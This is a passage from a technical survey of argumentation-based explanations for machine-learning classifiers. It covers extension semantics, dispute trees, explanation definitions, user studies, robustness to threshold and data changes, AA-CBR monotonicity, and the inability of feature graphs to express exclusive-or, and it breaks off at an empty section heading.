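Adding preferences makes acceptance hard again. Bienvenu and Bourgaux show that the database repairs that correspond to stable extensions are quick to check individually, but deciding whether at least one of them supports a query answer is NP-complete, and deciding whether all of them do is coNP-complete. Finding a single stable extension remains easy. An algorithm can go through the arguments in an order that respects the preferences and accept each one that doesn't conflict with those already accepted. Any argument left out conflicts with one accepted earlier, which attacks it. Several orders may respect the preferences and lead to different extensions, so an explanation produced this way can depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

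Solvers for the harder questions typically translate the graph into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, which looks for true or false values for the variables that satisfy the formula. One call to the SAT solver can find a stable extension or show that none exists. Questions about every preferred extension, or about semi-stable extensions, may need many calls.

A program could handle the published feature graphs by brute force, testing every set of arguments. The converted Titanic and diabetes graphs from 2026 have 18 arguments each, which gives 262,144 sets per graph. Arg-XAI's 26 arguments give about 67 million sets, which an ordinary computer can still manage. A random forest with thousands of rule arguments has far too many sets for this method.

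## From an accepted set to an explanation a person can read

An extension lists the accepted arguments but not the reasons for accepting them. In the original loan file, high income (a) and high debts (b) attack each other, both attack the argument from the missing credit record (c), and c attacks the claim that the file can be scored (d). The preferred extensions are {a, d} and {b, d}, and the grounded extension is empty. An applicant who asks why the missing record didn't count won't find the answer in these sets, because none of them contains c.

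### Dispute trees

A dispute tree lays out the reasons as a debate between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent opens with the argument in question. The opponent answers with every argument that attacks it, each on its own branch. On each branch, the proponent must reply with one argument that attacks the opponent's. A branch ends when the opponent has no answer, but it may go on forever. If no argument appears on both sides, the proponent's arguments form an admissible set, so some preferred extension contains the opening argument. If the tree is also finite, the opening argument is in the grounded extension too.

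Suppose the proponent opens with d. The opponent answers with c, the proponent replies with a, the opponent answers with b, and the proponent can only reply with a again. The last two moves then repeat forever. The proponent always has a reply and never uses an opponent's argument, so d can be accepted under preferred semantics. It can't be accepted under grounded semantics, because the tree is infinite. A program has to cut such a tree at the first repetition, and it should mark the cut in the explanation, because the repetition shows that only a defends a against b. If the lender learns that the debts belong to someone else (e), the proponent can answer b with e, which ends the debate.

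The proponent loses a debate about c. The opponent attacks c with both a (the income) and b (the debts). Only b attacks a, and only a attacks b, so the proponent has to use each against the other. The proponent then relies on the same two arguments that the opponent used against c, so no admissible set contains c.

The dispute trees in AA-CBR are finite as long as the past cases don't contradict one another. (Arg-XAI's trees look similar but also show supports.)

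### Explaining acceptance and non-acceptance

Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, define explanations that work with many different semantics. They say that x defends y if x attacks an attacker of y, or if a chain of such defences leads from x to y. An indirect attacker of y is an argument that attacks one of y's defenders. For an extension E, the two basic explanations are:

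- why E accepts y: the members of E that defend y;
- why E does not accept y: the direct and indirect attackers of y that E does not attack.

The loan file gives these answers:

| Question | Grounded, E = ∅ | Preferred, E = {a, d} | Preferred, E = {b, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is c not accepted? | a and b | a | b |
| Why is d accepted, or not? | not accepted, because of a, b and c | accepted, because of a | accepted, because of b |

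Under preferred semantics, c is rejected in both extensions, in one because of the income and in the other because of the debts. Under grounded semantics, c is undecided rather than rejected, because a and b both attack it but neither is accepted. The question "why is this argument rejected?" then has no correct answer, so the program should first correct the question. Borg and Bex's definition covers rejected and undecided arguments together, but a program can separate them by checking whether any direct attacker is accepted.

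The grounded answer for d lists a and b as reasons against d, although each of them attacks c and so defends d. They are listed because they also attack each other, so each attacks a defender of d. A reader who saw only the list would wrongly conclude that a high income counts against scoring the file.

An acceptance explanation is empty exactly when nothing attacks the argument, so a program needs a separate sentence for that case, such as "nothing in the file counts against this". Once the extensions are known, computing the explanations takes polynomial time.

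To shorten explanations, Borg and Bex also define necessary and sufficient arguments. A set is sufficient for accepting y if it is conflict-free, defends y and its own members, and contains only arguments that bear on y through a chain of attacks. An argument is necessary if it defends y and every admissible set that contains y also contains it. For d, {a} and {b} are each sufficient and no other argument is necessary, which matches the intuition that either a known income or a known debt is enough. The contents of an argument can also be necessary. If the income and the debts both come from the same tax return, the return is necessary for accepting d even though neither argument is.

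These definitions use admissible sets, so the answer doesn't depend on the semantics. This can produce odd results. Suppose the lender finds a credit record under the applicant's former name (f), which attacks c. Nothing attacks f, so every preferred extension contains it, and d is in the grounded extension because of f. Yet f is not necessary, because {a, d} is admissible without it. Borg and Bex state that the necessary arguments are those shared by the explanations from every extension. This is true for admissible sets, but this example and one of their own contradict it for grounded and preferred semantics.

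For an argument that isn't accepted, x is necessary if deleting x from the graph would get the argument accepted. This test does depend on the semantics. Under grounded semantics, deleting any one of a, b or c would get d accepted, so all three are necessary. Deleting the high income works because the debts are then accepted and defeat c. But this is poor advice for an applicant, who can't delete an income, only change it, and the new income would bring its own arguments.

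### Labelling each argument with its reason

Liao and van der Torre (2020), in *Explanation Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, attach the reason to the extension itself. An explanation semantics returns extensions in which every accepted argument has a label, which is a set of arguments that explains it. They list properties that the labels might have, including these:

- Uniqueness: each accepted argument has one label.
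- Acceptance: the label contains only accepted arguments.
- Indirect defence: starting from the label and repeatedly adding whatever the set defends eventually reaches the argument.
- Direct defence: the label defends the argument in a single step.
- Minimality: no smaller label would achieve indirect defence.

In the loan file, the extension {a, d} has only one labelling with all five properties, which labels both a and d with {a}. For {b, d}, both labels are {b}. When an argument is labelled with itself, accepting it is a free choice, which a list of accepted arguments would not show. The applicant can see that the file can be scored because of the income, and that only the income itself supports accepting the income. However, the labels can't explain why c is rejected, because only accepted arguments have them.

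Minimality gives uninformative explanations where the evidence is clearest. With the mistaken debts (e) in the file, the grounded extension is {a, d, e}. We can reach all three arguments by starting from the empty set and repeatedly adding whatever the current set defends, so every minimal label is empty. Direct defence gives a more useful chain, in which e explains a and a explains d. Liao and van der Torre use a similar chain to show that minimality and direct defence can be incompatible.

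The labels may not be unique either. In a one-way ring of four arguments, each attacking the next, a preferred extension contains two arguments opposite each other. Four labellings satisfy every property other than direct defence, and only one also satisfies it. In that labelling, the two arguments explain each other. Liao and van der Torre's transitivity property rules out this circular explanation by requiring a label to include the labels of its members.

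### Undecided arguments and rival extensions

The explanation should make clear that "undecided" describes the graph, not the classifier, which has returned a class even if the grounded extension is empty. For the loan file, a useful message would explain that income and debts support different outcomes, that the recorded conflicts don't determine which matters more, and that the status of c, the missing record, is therefore also undecided. Calling c "rejected" or leaving it out would hide this.

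When there are several extensions, the explanation should give the choice behind each one and then what they share, because showing only the extension that matches the classifier's decision would make a contested case look settled. Here, the extensions differ on whether income or debts prevail, but the missing record doesn't count in either. The explanation should also identify the matching extension and state that the graph doesn't show why the classifier favoured that side.

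In *Enumerating Preferred Extensions*, Toniolo, Norman and Oren study whether people find a conclusion more believable when more preferred extensions contain it. Reporting this count is risky because it can change without any new evidence about the conclusion. Suppose the loan file gains two more arguments, that the applicant will repay early and that the applicant will repay on schedule. They attack each other, and b attacks both. The extension with a splits in two, so a belongs to two of three extensions instead of one of two, although nobody has learned anything new about the income.

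### Everyday argumentative explanations

The idea of an everyday explanation comes from Tim Miller, who reviewed social-science research on how people explain things to one another. Such explanations are contrastive (why this outcome and not another), selected (a few causes, not all of them) and social (fitted to the listener). *Everyday Argumentative Explanations for AI* (van Lente, 2022) presents EVAX, a method for producing them for any classifier.

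EVAX makes one argument for each pair of a feature value and a class. The argument's strength is the share of training cases with that value that the classifier assigns to that class. To explain a decision, EVAX takes the arguments that match the case, keeping at most the 20 strongest by default. One argument attacks another if it favours a different class and is at least as strong. EVAX then computes the grounded extension.

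Suppose a lender's classifier predicts repayment for 80% of applicants with high incomes and default for 90% of those with heavy debts. An applicant with both gets four arguments:

| Argument | Strength | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Debts are heavy, so default | 0.9 | accepted |
| Income is high, so repay | 0.8 | rejected |
| Income is high, so default | 0.2 | accepted |
| Debts are heavy, so repay | 0.1 | rejected |

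The strongest argument defeats every argument for the other class, so all the arguments for its own class are accepted, however weak, including "income is high, so default". The prediction is always the class of the strongest argument, unless arguments for different classes tie for strongest. None of van Lente's tests produced an empty grounded extension, so picking the class of the strongest argument would have given the same predictions without any semantics.

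The program can present the result as a short exchange between a proponent and an opponent. This resembles a dispute tree, but an arrow means only that two conclusions differ, so a weaker argument may appear to attack a stronger one. EVAX can instead show a single argument for the predicted class, the one with the rarest feature value, because people tend to explain events by what was unusual. If high incomes are rarer than heavy debts, EVAX would then explain the predicted default by the applicant's high income. Lowering the limit on the number of arguments would make this less likely.

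Van Lente tested EVAX on four datasets, with four types of model on each. It matched the model's prediction on 95% of test cases on average, ranging from 86% for a neural network on wines to 100% for several models on mushrooms and irises. The smallest explanation that kept the prediction always had one argument, because the strongest argument wins. The high agreement is less impressive than it looks, because on the income data the models were right for only 72% to 78% of people. A model would score roughly the same by always predicting the lower income bracket, and such predictions are easy to match. A match also doesn't show that the model relied on the feature in EVAX's explanation. Van Lente leaves a user study to future work.

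### Do people judge arguments as the semantics do?

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) recruited people in offices and shopping malls in Dubai for *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*. In the first experiment, 20 participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in a conclusion, such as that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. The average rating was 5.9 when the argument was presented alone, 4.0 when another argument attacked it, and 5.2 when a further argument defeated the attacker. Grounded and preferred semantics both accept the original argument in the last case, but neither predicts that confidence will stay below its starting level.

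The second experiment, with 47 participants, compared this simple defence with a graph of the same shape as the loan file, in which two arguments defeat the attacker but also attack each other. Confidence recovered about equally in both. Since grounded semantics leaves the original argument undecided in the second graph, Rahwan and colleagues took the result as evidence for preferred semantics. But with so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

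The participants also may not have had the intended graph in mind. In pilot studies for *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018), only 17% of students and 44% of argumentation experts read the supposedly one-way attacks from the Dubai experiments as one-way. Most thought the arguments attacked each other. If every attack in the second graph runs both ways, the disputed attacker has a preferred extension of its own. The original argument is then not sceptically accepted under either semantics, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

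Cramer and Guillaume's main study used texts whose attacks people had mostly interpreted as intended. They gave 130 students in Luxembourg three to five arguments each and asked them to mark every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. The students answered alone, discussed the arguments in a group, and then gave a final individual answer. Preferred semantics and CF2 both predicted these answers better than grounded semantics. CF2 does not require an accepted set to defend itself, and it can accept one of three arguments that attack each other in a cycle. It also predicted the answers better than preferred semantics, but the two made different predictions for only one set of arguments, which 25 students saw.

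The next study gave a different ranking. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, tested 61 students on twelve graphs with three to eight arguments each. The arguments came from islanders who gave tips about buried treasure and accused one another of being untrustworthy, and the students also saw a drawing of the attacks. The table gives the share of final answers that each semantics predicted, where guessing would score about 33%:

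| Semantics | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.46% |
| Grounded | 74.97% |
| Preferred | 68.42% |
| Semi-stable | 62.84% |

CF2 and grounded semantics did not differ significantly, and both predicted the students' answers better than the other two. Some students followed a simpler strategy that grounded semantics predicts very well, while others followed a more demanding one that CF2 mostly predicts, so an average over all students combines two ways of reasoning. The significance tests may also overstate certainty, because they count individual answers even though the students had discussed the graphs in 20 groups.

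These results don't support the idea that people naturally prefer the more decisive semi-stable semantics. But they don't rule out using semi-stable extensions as explanations, because the study compared each student answer with what all the extensions had in common. The 2026 method for causal feature graphs prints single extensions, which the students didn't judge.

In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren found that people's judgments of arguments in plain English matched the arguments' formal status in most cases. Sylwia Polberg and Anthony Hunter, whose work Cramer and Guillaume summarise, compared human reasoning with bipolar and probabilistic versions of abstract argumentation, which can represent support and degrees of belief respectively.

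Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the first Dubai experiment online with 130 participants, of whom 103 gave complete answers. Confidence again did not fully recover, reaching 5.21 compared with 5.61 for the argument alone. Showing all the arguments at once made little difference. Explaining the general rules beforehand raised the ratings but did not remove the gap. The researchers suggest that hearing one objection may lead people to think of others, and they question whether such findings can settle how people ought to reason.

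### Does the explanation help?

A semantics can match people's judgments without producing a useful explanation. A student who leaves every argument in the loan file undecided agrees perfectly with grounded semantics, but an applicant who receives the resulting empty set learns nothing about the decision. None of the experiments on semantics involved a classifier, so they can show whether readers would find a verdict on an argument natural, but not whether it would help them understand the model better.

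Persuasion is also a poor substitute for understanding. Rahwan and colleagues conclude that an artificial agent arguing with people may do better to avoid mentioning an objection, even one it can answer. A lender that followed this advice would leave out the applicant's debts whenever the classifier predicted repayment, which would make the explanation more convincing but less complete. Liao and van der Torre cite a finding by Ye and Johnson that justification is the most effective type of explanation for changing users' attitudes to a system. But a justification can change attitudes even when the system is wrong.

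A direct test would give some people the explanation and others only the prediction, then ask both groups what the classifier would do with a changed input, or whether its decision was a mistake. Little evidence of this kind exists for argument-based explanations of classifiers. van Lente describes one user experiment on DAX, a method that turns a neural network's neurons, or groups of them, into arguments. In that experiment, DAX had some advantages over other explanation methods for text classification. This result doesn't show whether people could use DAX's larger graphs, such as its explanation of why a network recognised an electric guitar in a photograph, which shows 5,145 arguments after leaving out almost 1.5 million others.

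## How explanations change when data, settings or model change

A lender that explains the same refusal twice, a month apart, should give the same explanation unless something relevant has changed. When the explanation comes from an argument graph, at least four kinds of change can alter it. Someone may adjust a setting, such as the income cut-off or the weakest correlation that counts as an attack. The lender may also build the graph from a different sample of past applicants, add newly decided cases, or replace the classifier. An explanation is more stable the less it changes in response, but this kind of stability is unrelated to stable semantics.

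Stability isn't always desirable, because an explanation should change if a new classifier makes decisions on a different basis. Arg-XAI and the causal method of 2026 build their graphs without using a classifier, so their explanations stay the same however the model changes.

### One deleted attack

The lender's file has five arguments. High income (a) and registered debts (b) attack each other. The other three arguments are files from three organisations, where c attacks d, d attacks e, and e attacks c. The debts also attack the bank's file (c) because it doesn't list them. Suppose the bank adds the debts to its file, which removes b's attack on c and changes nothing else.

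| Semantics | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | ∅ | ∅ |
| Preferred | {a}, {b, d} | {a}, {b} |
| Stable | {b, d} | none |
| Semi-stable | {b, d} | {a}, {b} |

Before the update, b could break the ring by defeating c. Afterwards no argument can break it, so no stable extension exists. Semi-stable semantics previously supported only the case for default, but now it gives equal support to repayment and default. Yet the bank has just confirmed the debts, so the evidence for default is, if anything, stronger. Preferred semantics keeps {a} throughout and loses only d. The grounded extension doesn't change either, but it is empty and so offers no explanation before or after the update.

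### Cut-offs and samples

In a graph built from data, an attack can vanish because a correlation falls just below a threshold. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* drops correlations weaker than 0.05, but a stricter filter has already acted by then. The causal discovery algorithm, FCI, begins by testing each pair of variables with nothing else held fixed, and removes the edge if the result isn't significant at the 0.01 level. With n records, an edge survives this test only if its correlation r satisfies

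|r| > tanh(2.576 ÷ √(n − 3)).

The boundary is about 0.086 for the 891 Titanic passengers and 0.093 for the 768 patients in the diabetes data. Both values are above the 0.05 threshold, so the threshold never removes an edge that FCI has found in these datasets. The significance level matters more, because relaxing it to 0.05 would lower the Titanic boundary to about 0.066.

Moving a bin boundary can have the same effect as moving a threshold. Suppose a lender has 1,000 past applicants, half with low incomes. Of the 500 with low incomes, 275 defaulted, compared with 225 of the others. The correlation between low income and repayment is −0.10, which passes the test. If the lender raises the income cut-off slightly, 20 more applicants count as low-income, four of whom defaulted. The correlation weakens to −0.076, below the magnitude of 0.081 that the test requires for 1,000 records, so the attack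 disappears even though the classifier and the applicants haven't changed.

Arg-XAI's removal percentage, which decides whether an attack runs both ways, is another sensitive setting. In the example with 507 records of A and 117 of B, the tool deletes the arrow from B to A at 30% but would keep it at 23%. If A and B were the only arguments, the grounded extension would be {A} at the first setting and empty at the second. (The 0.55 cut-off for attacks between rules inferred from a neural network is a similar choice.)

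Sampling error also matters near the boundary. Suppose the true correlation between two feature values is −0.1. In samples of 891 records, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.034, so roughly a third of samples would lose the attack at FCI's first test. If five attacks were this close to the boundary and varied independently, about 87% of samples would lose at least one. Sufficient reasons also depend on the sample, since at least 96% of these reasons still had attackers with half of all possible inputs sampled.

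### Which changes an extension survives

Not every change to the attacks affects the result. *A Principle-based Robustness Analysis of Admissibility-based Argumentation Semantics* (Rienstra, Sakama and colleagues, 2020) classifies seven semantics by how adding or deleting one attack affects them. Persistence principles concern whether an existing extension or labelling survives, and monotonicity principles whether new ones appear.

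Whether an extension survives the change depends on the statuses that the attacker and its target had beforehand. The table's answers for the four semantics follow from their definitions. "Yes" means that the extension always survives with every argument's status unchanged, and "no" means that it might not. A dash marks cases that can't arise because a stable extension leaves no argument undecided.

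| Change | Grounded | Preferred | Stable | Semi-stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an attack on a rejected argument | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Add: rejected attacks accepted | no | yes | yes | no |
| Add: rejected attacks undecided | yes | yes | – | no |
| Add: undecided attacks undecided | yes | no | – | no |
| Add: undecided attacks accepted | no | no | – | no |
| Add: accepted attacks undecided | no | no | – | no |
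| Add: accepted attacks accepted | no | no | no | no |
| Delete an attack by a rejected argument | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Delete: undecided attacks rejected | yes | yes | – | no |
| Delete: undecided attacks undecided | no | no | – | no |
| Delete: accepted attacks rejected | no | no | no | no |

Grounded and preferred semantics are sensitive to different changes. If y attacks x and there are no other attacks, the grounded extension is {y}. Adding an attack from x to y empties it, because there is no longer an unattacked argument from which to build a defence. Under preferred semantics, {y} remains an extension and {x} becomes a second one. In the ring of three files, taken on its own, adding an attack from d to c leaves the grounded extension empty but changes the only preferred extension from the empty set to {d}.

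Semi-stable semantics does not guarantee that an extension survives a change, because it compares each admissible set with all the others, and the change may leave another set with fewer undecided arguments. For example, suppose b's attack on c is restored in the lender's file. The extension {a} is still preferred, because b is rejected in it and so b's attacks have no effect. But {b, d} now leaves no argument undecided, so {a} is no longer semi-stable.

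A semi-stable extension that is also stable is safer, because the stable column then applies to it. The published Titanic and diabetes profiles are stable if all the attacks between rival values are present. Since those attacks are certain, deleting attacks based on correlations cannot destroy such a profile; only a new attack between two of its members can. If the bins and directions stay fixed, raising the correlation threshold therefore keeps every full profile and may add others that compete with it.

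According to *Dung's semantics satisfy attack removal monotonicity* (2020), deleting attacks on an argument never lowers its degree of acceptance under grounded, complete, preferred or stable semantics. For preferred semantics, part of the reason is that an admissible set containing the argument contains none of its attackers, so the set can't have relied on the deleted attacks. This guarantee doesn't extend to other arguments. In the lender's file, deleting b's attack on c helps c, which was rejected in one preferred extension and is now undecided in both. But d, which needed b to defeat c, is no longer accepted in either.

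When a graph includes supports, one change can alter several attacks. In *A Principle-Based Robustness Analysis of Labeling-Based Bipolar Argumentation Semantics*, Al Anaissy, Chen and colleagues compare seven treatments of support. Adding an attack on a rejected argument is harmless under all seven, but adding an attack by a rejected argument can change which arguments are accepted if the conversion adds only supported attacks. Suppose s supports x, and s and y are accepted while x is rejected. If x gains an attack on y, then s gains one too, and s and y can no longer both be accepted. The deductive reading prevents this because rejecting x requires rejecting s. In the diabetes graph, where conversion turned 13 attacks into 100, losing one correlation could remove several attacks at once.

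### Giving each attack a probability

Instead of fixing a threshold, one can allow for uncertainty about which attacks exist. The constellation approach gives each attack a probability and considers every graph that could result. Suppose x attacks y with probability 0.3, and y attacks z with probability 0.4. If the attacks are independent, there are four possible graphs:

| Attacks present | Probability | Accepted arguments |
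|---|---|---|
| both | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | x, z |
| x on y only | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | x, z |
| y on z only | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | x, y |
| neither | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | x, y, z |

None of these graphs has a cycle, so all four semantics agree on each one. Adding the probabilities gives 0.30 for {x, z}, 0.28 for {x, y} and 0.42 for {x, y, z}. The most probable extension contains all three arguments because each attack is more likely to be absent than present.

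Arg-XAI uses a looser score, the total probability of the graphs in which a set is admissible. For {x, z}, these graphs include the one with no attacks, and the score is 0.72. The score favours small sets, since {x} and the empty set are admissible in all four graphs and score 1.

Using the size of a correlation as an attack's probability treats a weak association as an unlikely one. It also ignores sample size, so more data would not make the graph more certain. A correlation of −0.2 becomes an attack with probability 0.2 whether it comes from 50 records or 50,000, even though its standard error is about 0.14 in the first case and 0.004 in the second.

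Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the attacks are independent, but in feature graphs they often aren't. "Male" is true exactly when "female" is false, so an attack by "male" on "survived" and one by "female" on "died" rest on the same correlation. If its size is 0.5, multiplying gives a total probability of 0.5 to graphs that contain exactly one of these attacks, although the data can't support one without the other.

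The method in *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* keeps only the 50 most probable graphs, which can be a small and unusual selection. Suppose a graph has 20 uncertain attacks, each present with probability 0.2, so that four are present on average. The most probable graph has none, the next 20 have one each, and the remaining 29 have two each. Together, these 50 graphs account for about 9% of the total probability.

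Attacks between rival values are still certain. If all other weights in the diabetes graph were below 0.5, its most probable version would contain only these attacks. The eight features and the outcome have two values each, so this version would have 2⁹ = 512 stable extensions, one for every combination of values. High glucose would then be compatible with both "diabetes" and "no diabetes".

Resampling would give a more meaningful probability. It would involve drawing new samples from the table with replacement, rebuilding the graph from each, and measuring the share of graphs in which an extension reappears. That share would depend on the amount of data, and resampling would preserve the dependence between related attacks.

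### Adding cases to AA-CBR

AA-CBR, the classifier whose arguments are past cases, routinely receives new cases. A surprising case should be able to change later predictions, but a case the classifier would have predicted correctly shouldn't, because it seems to add nothing. A classifier is cautiously monotonic if adding one of its own predictions to its data never changes another prediction.

Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that ordinary AA-CBR lacks this property. In their toy legal system, the default is "not guilty" and there are four precedents:

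| Precedent | Verdict |
|---|---|
| homicide | guilty |
| homicide in self-defence | not guilty |
| defamation | guilty |
| defamation by a true allegation | not guilty |

One new defendant killed in self-defence and committed defamation, with no proof that the allegation was true. The defamation precedent applies without its exception, so AA-CBR predicts "guilty". A second defendant did the same, but the allegation was true. Both exceptions apply, so AA-CBR predicts "not guilty".

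Suppose a court convicts the first defendant, as predicted, and the conviction joins the casebase. It is more specific than the self-defence precedent and has the opposite verdict, so it attacks that precedent. This defeats the self-defence exception, so the homicide precedent counts again and the prediction for the second defendant becomes "guilty". The explanation is also misleading, because the first defendant's conviction rested on defamation but now helps to convict the second defendant of homicide.

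The cumulative version of AA-CBR adds a case only if the graph built from less specific cases mislabels it, so it would leave out the first conviction. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that this version is cautiously monotonic. Adding a correctly predicted case does not change the graph, so the predictions and explanations stay the same.

A set of 32 American trade-secret cases illustrates the difference between ordinary and cumulative AA-CBR. The two versions produce identical graphs for these cases once the program deletes those that can't affect the outcome. Suppose a lawyer for the plaintiffs has two new cases, and the second has one extra factor in the defendant's favour. Ordinary AA-CBR predicts a win in the first and a loss in the second. If the court decides the first case as predicted and the program adds it, the prediction for the second becomes a win. The lawyer could gain this advantage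 just by choosing the order of the cases, without offering any new legal reason, but the cumulative version prevents this.

The cumulative version is noise-tolerant because, as Paulino-Passos and Toni prove, it never keeps both of two contradictory cases. But other cases can affect which one it keeps in an odd way. Suppose the casebase contains only one conviction and one acquittal for homicide in self-defence. The default already predicts an acquittal, so the program adds only the conviction and predicts "guilty" for the next such defendant. If the casebase also contains a conviction for plain homicide, the graph already predicts "guilty" for self-defence, so the program keeps the acquittal instead and predicts "not guilty". The extra conviction changes the prediction from "guilty" to "not guilty", whereas ordinary AA-CBR would predict "guilty" both times.

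Cautious monotonicity doesn't rule this out, because the graph had not predicted the conviction for plain homicide.

### When equally accurate models disagree

If a lender trains several neural networks on the same data, changing only their random starting values, the networks may be about equally accurate but give different decisions for some applicants. Someone refused a loan may want a counterfactual, meaning a changed application that would have been accepted, but a counterfactual computed for one network may fail for another. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* uses argumentation to choose a prediction and its counterfactuals together.

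Each model and each counterfactual is an argument, and a model and its own counterfactual support each other. Two models conflict if they classify the applicant differently. A model conflicts with a counterfactual that would not change its decision. Both sides of a conflict attack each other unless the user prefers one model to another, in which case only the preferred side attacks. The method selects an extension with the most arguments.

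The researchers compared four semantics for bipolar frameworks and proved that they reduce to two in these graphs. Stable semantics gives the same extensions as d-preferred semantics, which takes the largest admissible sets after taking indirect attacks into account. The other two, s-preferred and c-preferred, give the same extensions as each other and keep every model together with its own counterfactual. D-preferred semantics can separate a model from its counterfactual and may select two counterfactuals and no model.

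Small preferences between models can reverse the decision. In one of the paper's examples, models 1, 2 and 3 refuse the applicant, while models 4 and 5 accept. Model 2 conflicts with the counterfactuals of models 1 and 3, and model 1 conflicts with model 2's counterfactual. If all the models rank equally, the two largest extensions contain models 1 and 3 and models 4 and 5 respectively. The published program breaks such a tie in favour of the majority prediction, so it refuses the applicant. The example then ranks the models by accuracy, which ranges from 0.85 to 0.87, with simplicity as a tie-breaker. Models 1 and 3 can no longer counter model 2's attacks, but model 5 can because it ranks equal to model 2. The largest extension now contains models 4 and 5, so the applicant is accepted.

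For the experiments, the researchers trained 150 networks on each of three datasets: heloc (loan approval), compas (reoffending) and credit (credit risk). They drew sets of 10, 20 or 30 networks and repeated each test five times. The table gives accuracy for sets of 30, using the s-preferred rule in the last two columns:

| Data | Average network | Majority vote | Argumentation, no preference | Argumentation, preferring accuracy |
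|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.710 | 0.728 |
| compas | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.858 | 0.869 |
| credit | 0.660 | 0.709 | 0.682 | 0.710 |

The last column looks best, but we can learn little from it about argumentation. The networks in each set all had different accuracies, so ranking them by accuracy makes every attack run in only one direction. Nothing attacks the most accurate network, so it belongs to every extension and determines the prediction. The researchers also ranked the networks on the same test inputs they used to evaluate the result, so the column reports the best network's score on the data used to select it. Without a preference, argumentation was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote on the credit data, although the paper concludes that the method doesn't compromise accuracy.

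The evidence for better counterfactuals is stronger. When the researchers took a majority vote and returned every winning network's counterfactual, at least one counterfactual nearly always failed for another winning network. When they kept only counterfactuals that worked for every winning network, they found none for up to 70% of inputs. The s-preferred rule always returned at least one counterfactual, and all those it returned worked for every network it selected. The choice of semantics made little difference in practice. Even the d-preferred rule always returned a model and a counterfactual, and it kept them properly paired for more than 95% of inputs.

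These guarantees cover only the selected networks, so a counterfactual may still fail for a network that the method left out or one that the lender trains next year. The reported averages also don't show how often an applicant would receive different advice from another set of 30 networks, which would directly measure stability under a change of model.

### The tests on feature graphs

*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* compares graphs of feature values from the method's two FCI runs on the Titanic data. The researchers found consistent directions in the graphs and took this as a sign of robustness. But both runs used the same passengers and bins, so the comparison can't show how the graph would change with a new sample or a different age cut-off.

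The researchers don't report extensions for other significance levels, other bins or more than 50 possible graphs, and they leave robustness to shifts in the data for future work. Bistarelli and colleagues chose Arg-XAI's settings for the Titanic run, including a correlation threshold of 0.17, to keep the graph connected. This makes the graph easier to analyse, but it is no reason to expect the same extensions at 0.15 or 0.20.

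## What attacks between features can and cannot express

A graph of feature values may be unable to represent the classifier's rule, even if every sample and setting produces the same graph. An attack links two arguments, but a class may depend on a combination of values, none of which counts for or against it alone. The standard example is exclusive-or, which returns one class when two yes-or-no features differ and another when they agree.

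### Exclusive-or

Suppose a lender compares each application form with the applicant's tax record. The classifier flags the application if exactly one of the two lists a job, and passes it otherwise:

| Form lists a job | Tax record lists a job | Class |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | pass |
| no | yes | flag |
| yes | no | flag |
| yes | yes | pass |

A feature graph for this rule has six arguments: "form yes", "form no", "tax yes", "tax no", "flag" and "pass". Ideally, its stable extensions would be the four rows of the table.

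An attack between "form yes" and "flag", in either direction, would rule out the third row, because no extension could contain both. An attack between "form yes" and "pass" would rule out the fourth. Every feature value occurs with both classes, so no attack between a feature value and a class is possible. Each form value also occurs with each tax value, so they cannot attack each other either. That leaves only attacks between rivals, such as "form yes" and "form no". These must run both ways, because nothing else in a row could attack the rival it leaves out.

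The graph therefore consists of three separate pairs and has 2³ = 8 stable extensions. Four are the right rows, and the other four are the same rows with the wrong class. Preferred and semi-stable semantics return the same eight sets, and the grounded extension is empty. If both records list a job, the graph offers an explanation for either class.

Methods that build the graph from data would do no better. If the four rows are equally common, every correlation between a feature and the class is zero, so Arg-XAI finds no attack or support between them. FCI, the algorithm in the causal method, removes every edge in its first round of tests. Converting supports can't help, because there are none.

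Arguments that describe combinations of features avoid the problem. Amgoud and colleagues use this rule as an example, and when all inputs are considered, the only sufficient reason for a row's class is the full row. The four reasons never conflict, so all of them are accepted under every semantics. AA-CBR needs only three past cases and the default "pass" to express the rule. The two cases with a job in one record attack the default, and the case with a job in both records attacks those two.

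### Rules that single values can express

Some rules can be expressed without arguments for combinations of feature values. Suppose a lender predicts repayment if income is high and debts are low, and default otherwise. Let "low income" and "heavy debts" each attack "repay", let "repay" attack "default", and let the two values of each feature attack each other. Each stable extension then contains one value per feature. It contains "repay" unless it contains "low income" or "heavy debts", and it contains "default" exactly when it does not contain "repay". There are four stable extensions, one for each combination of feature values, and each contains the lender's prediction for that combination.

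With two classes and no impossible inputs, a rule works without extra arguments only if one class is a default that single feature values can overturn. The reason concerns open rows, where no single value settles the class. In an open row, only the accepted class can attack the other class. If some open rows have one class and some the other, the two classes must attack each other, so swapping the class in an open row gives another stable extension. Every row is open in exclusive-or and in a majority vote among three yes-or-no features.

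When some inputs are impossible, the direction of the attacks can help exclude them. *Compact Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) studies graphs in which every argument belongs to at least one extension. One of its examples can be read as a form on which people must tick exactly one of three boxes. The three "ticked" arguments attack one another, and each attacks its own "unticked" argument but is not attacked back. The stable extensions are the three valid forms. The form with no ticks is not stable, because its arguments attack nothing. If the "unticked" arguments attacked back, it would become a fourth stable extension.

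### Removing the wrong rows

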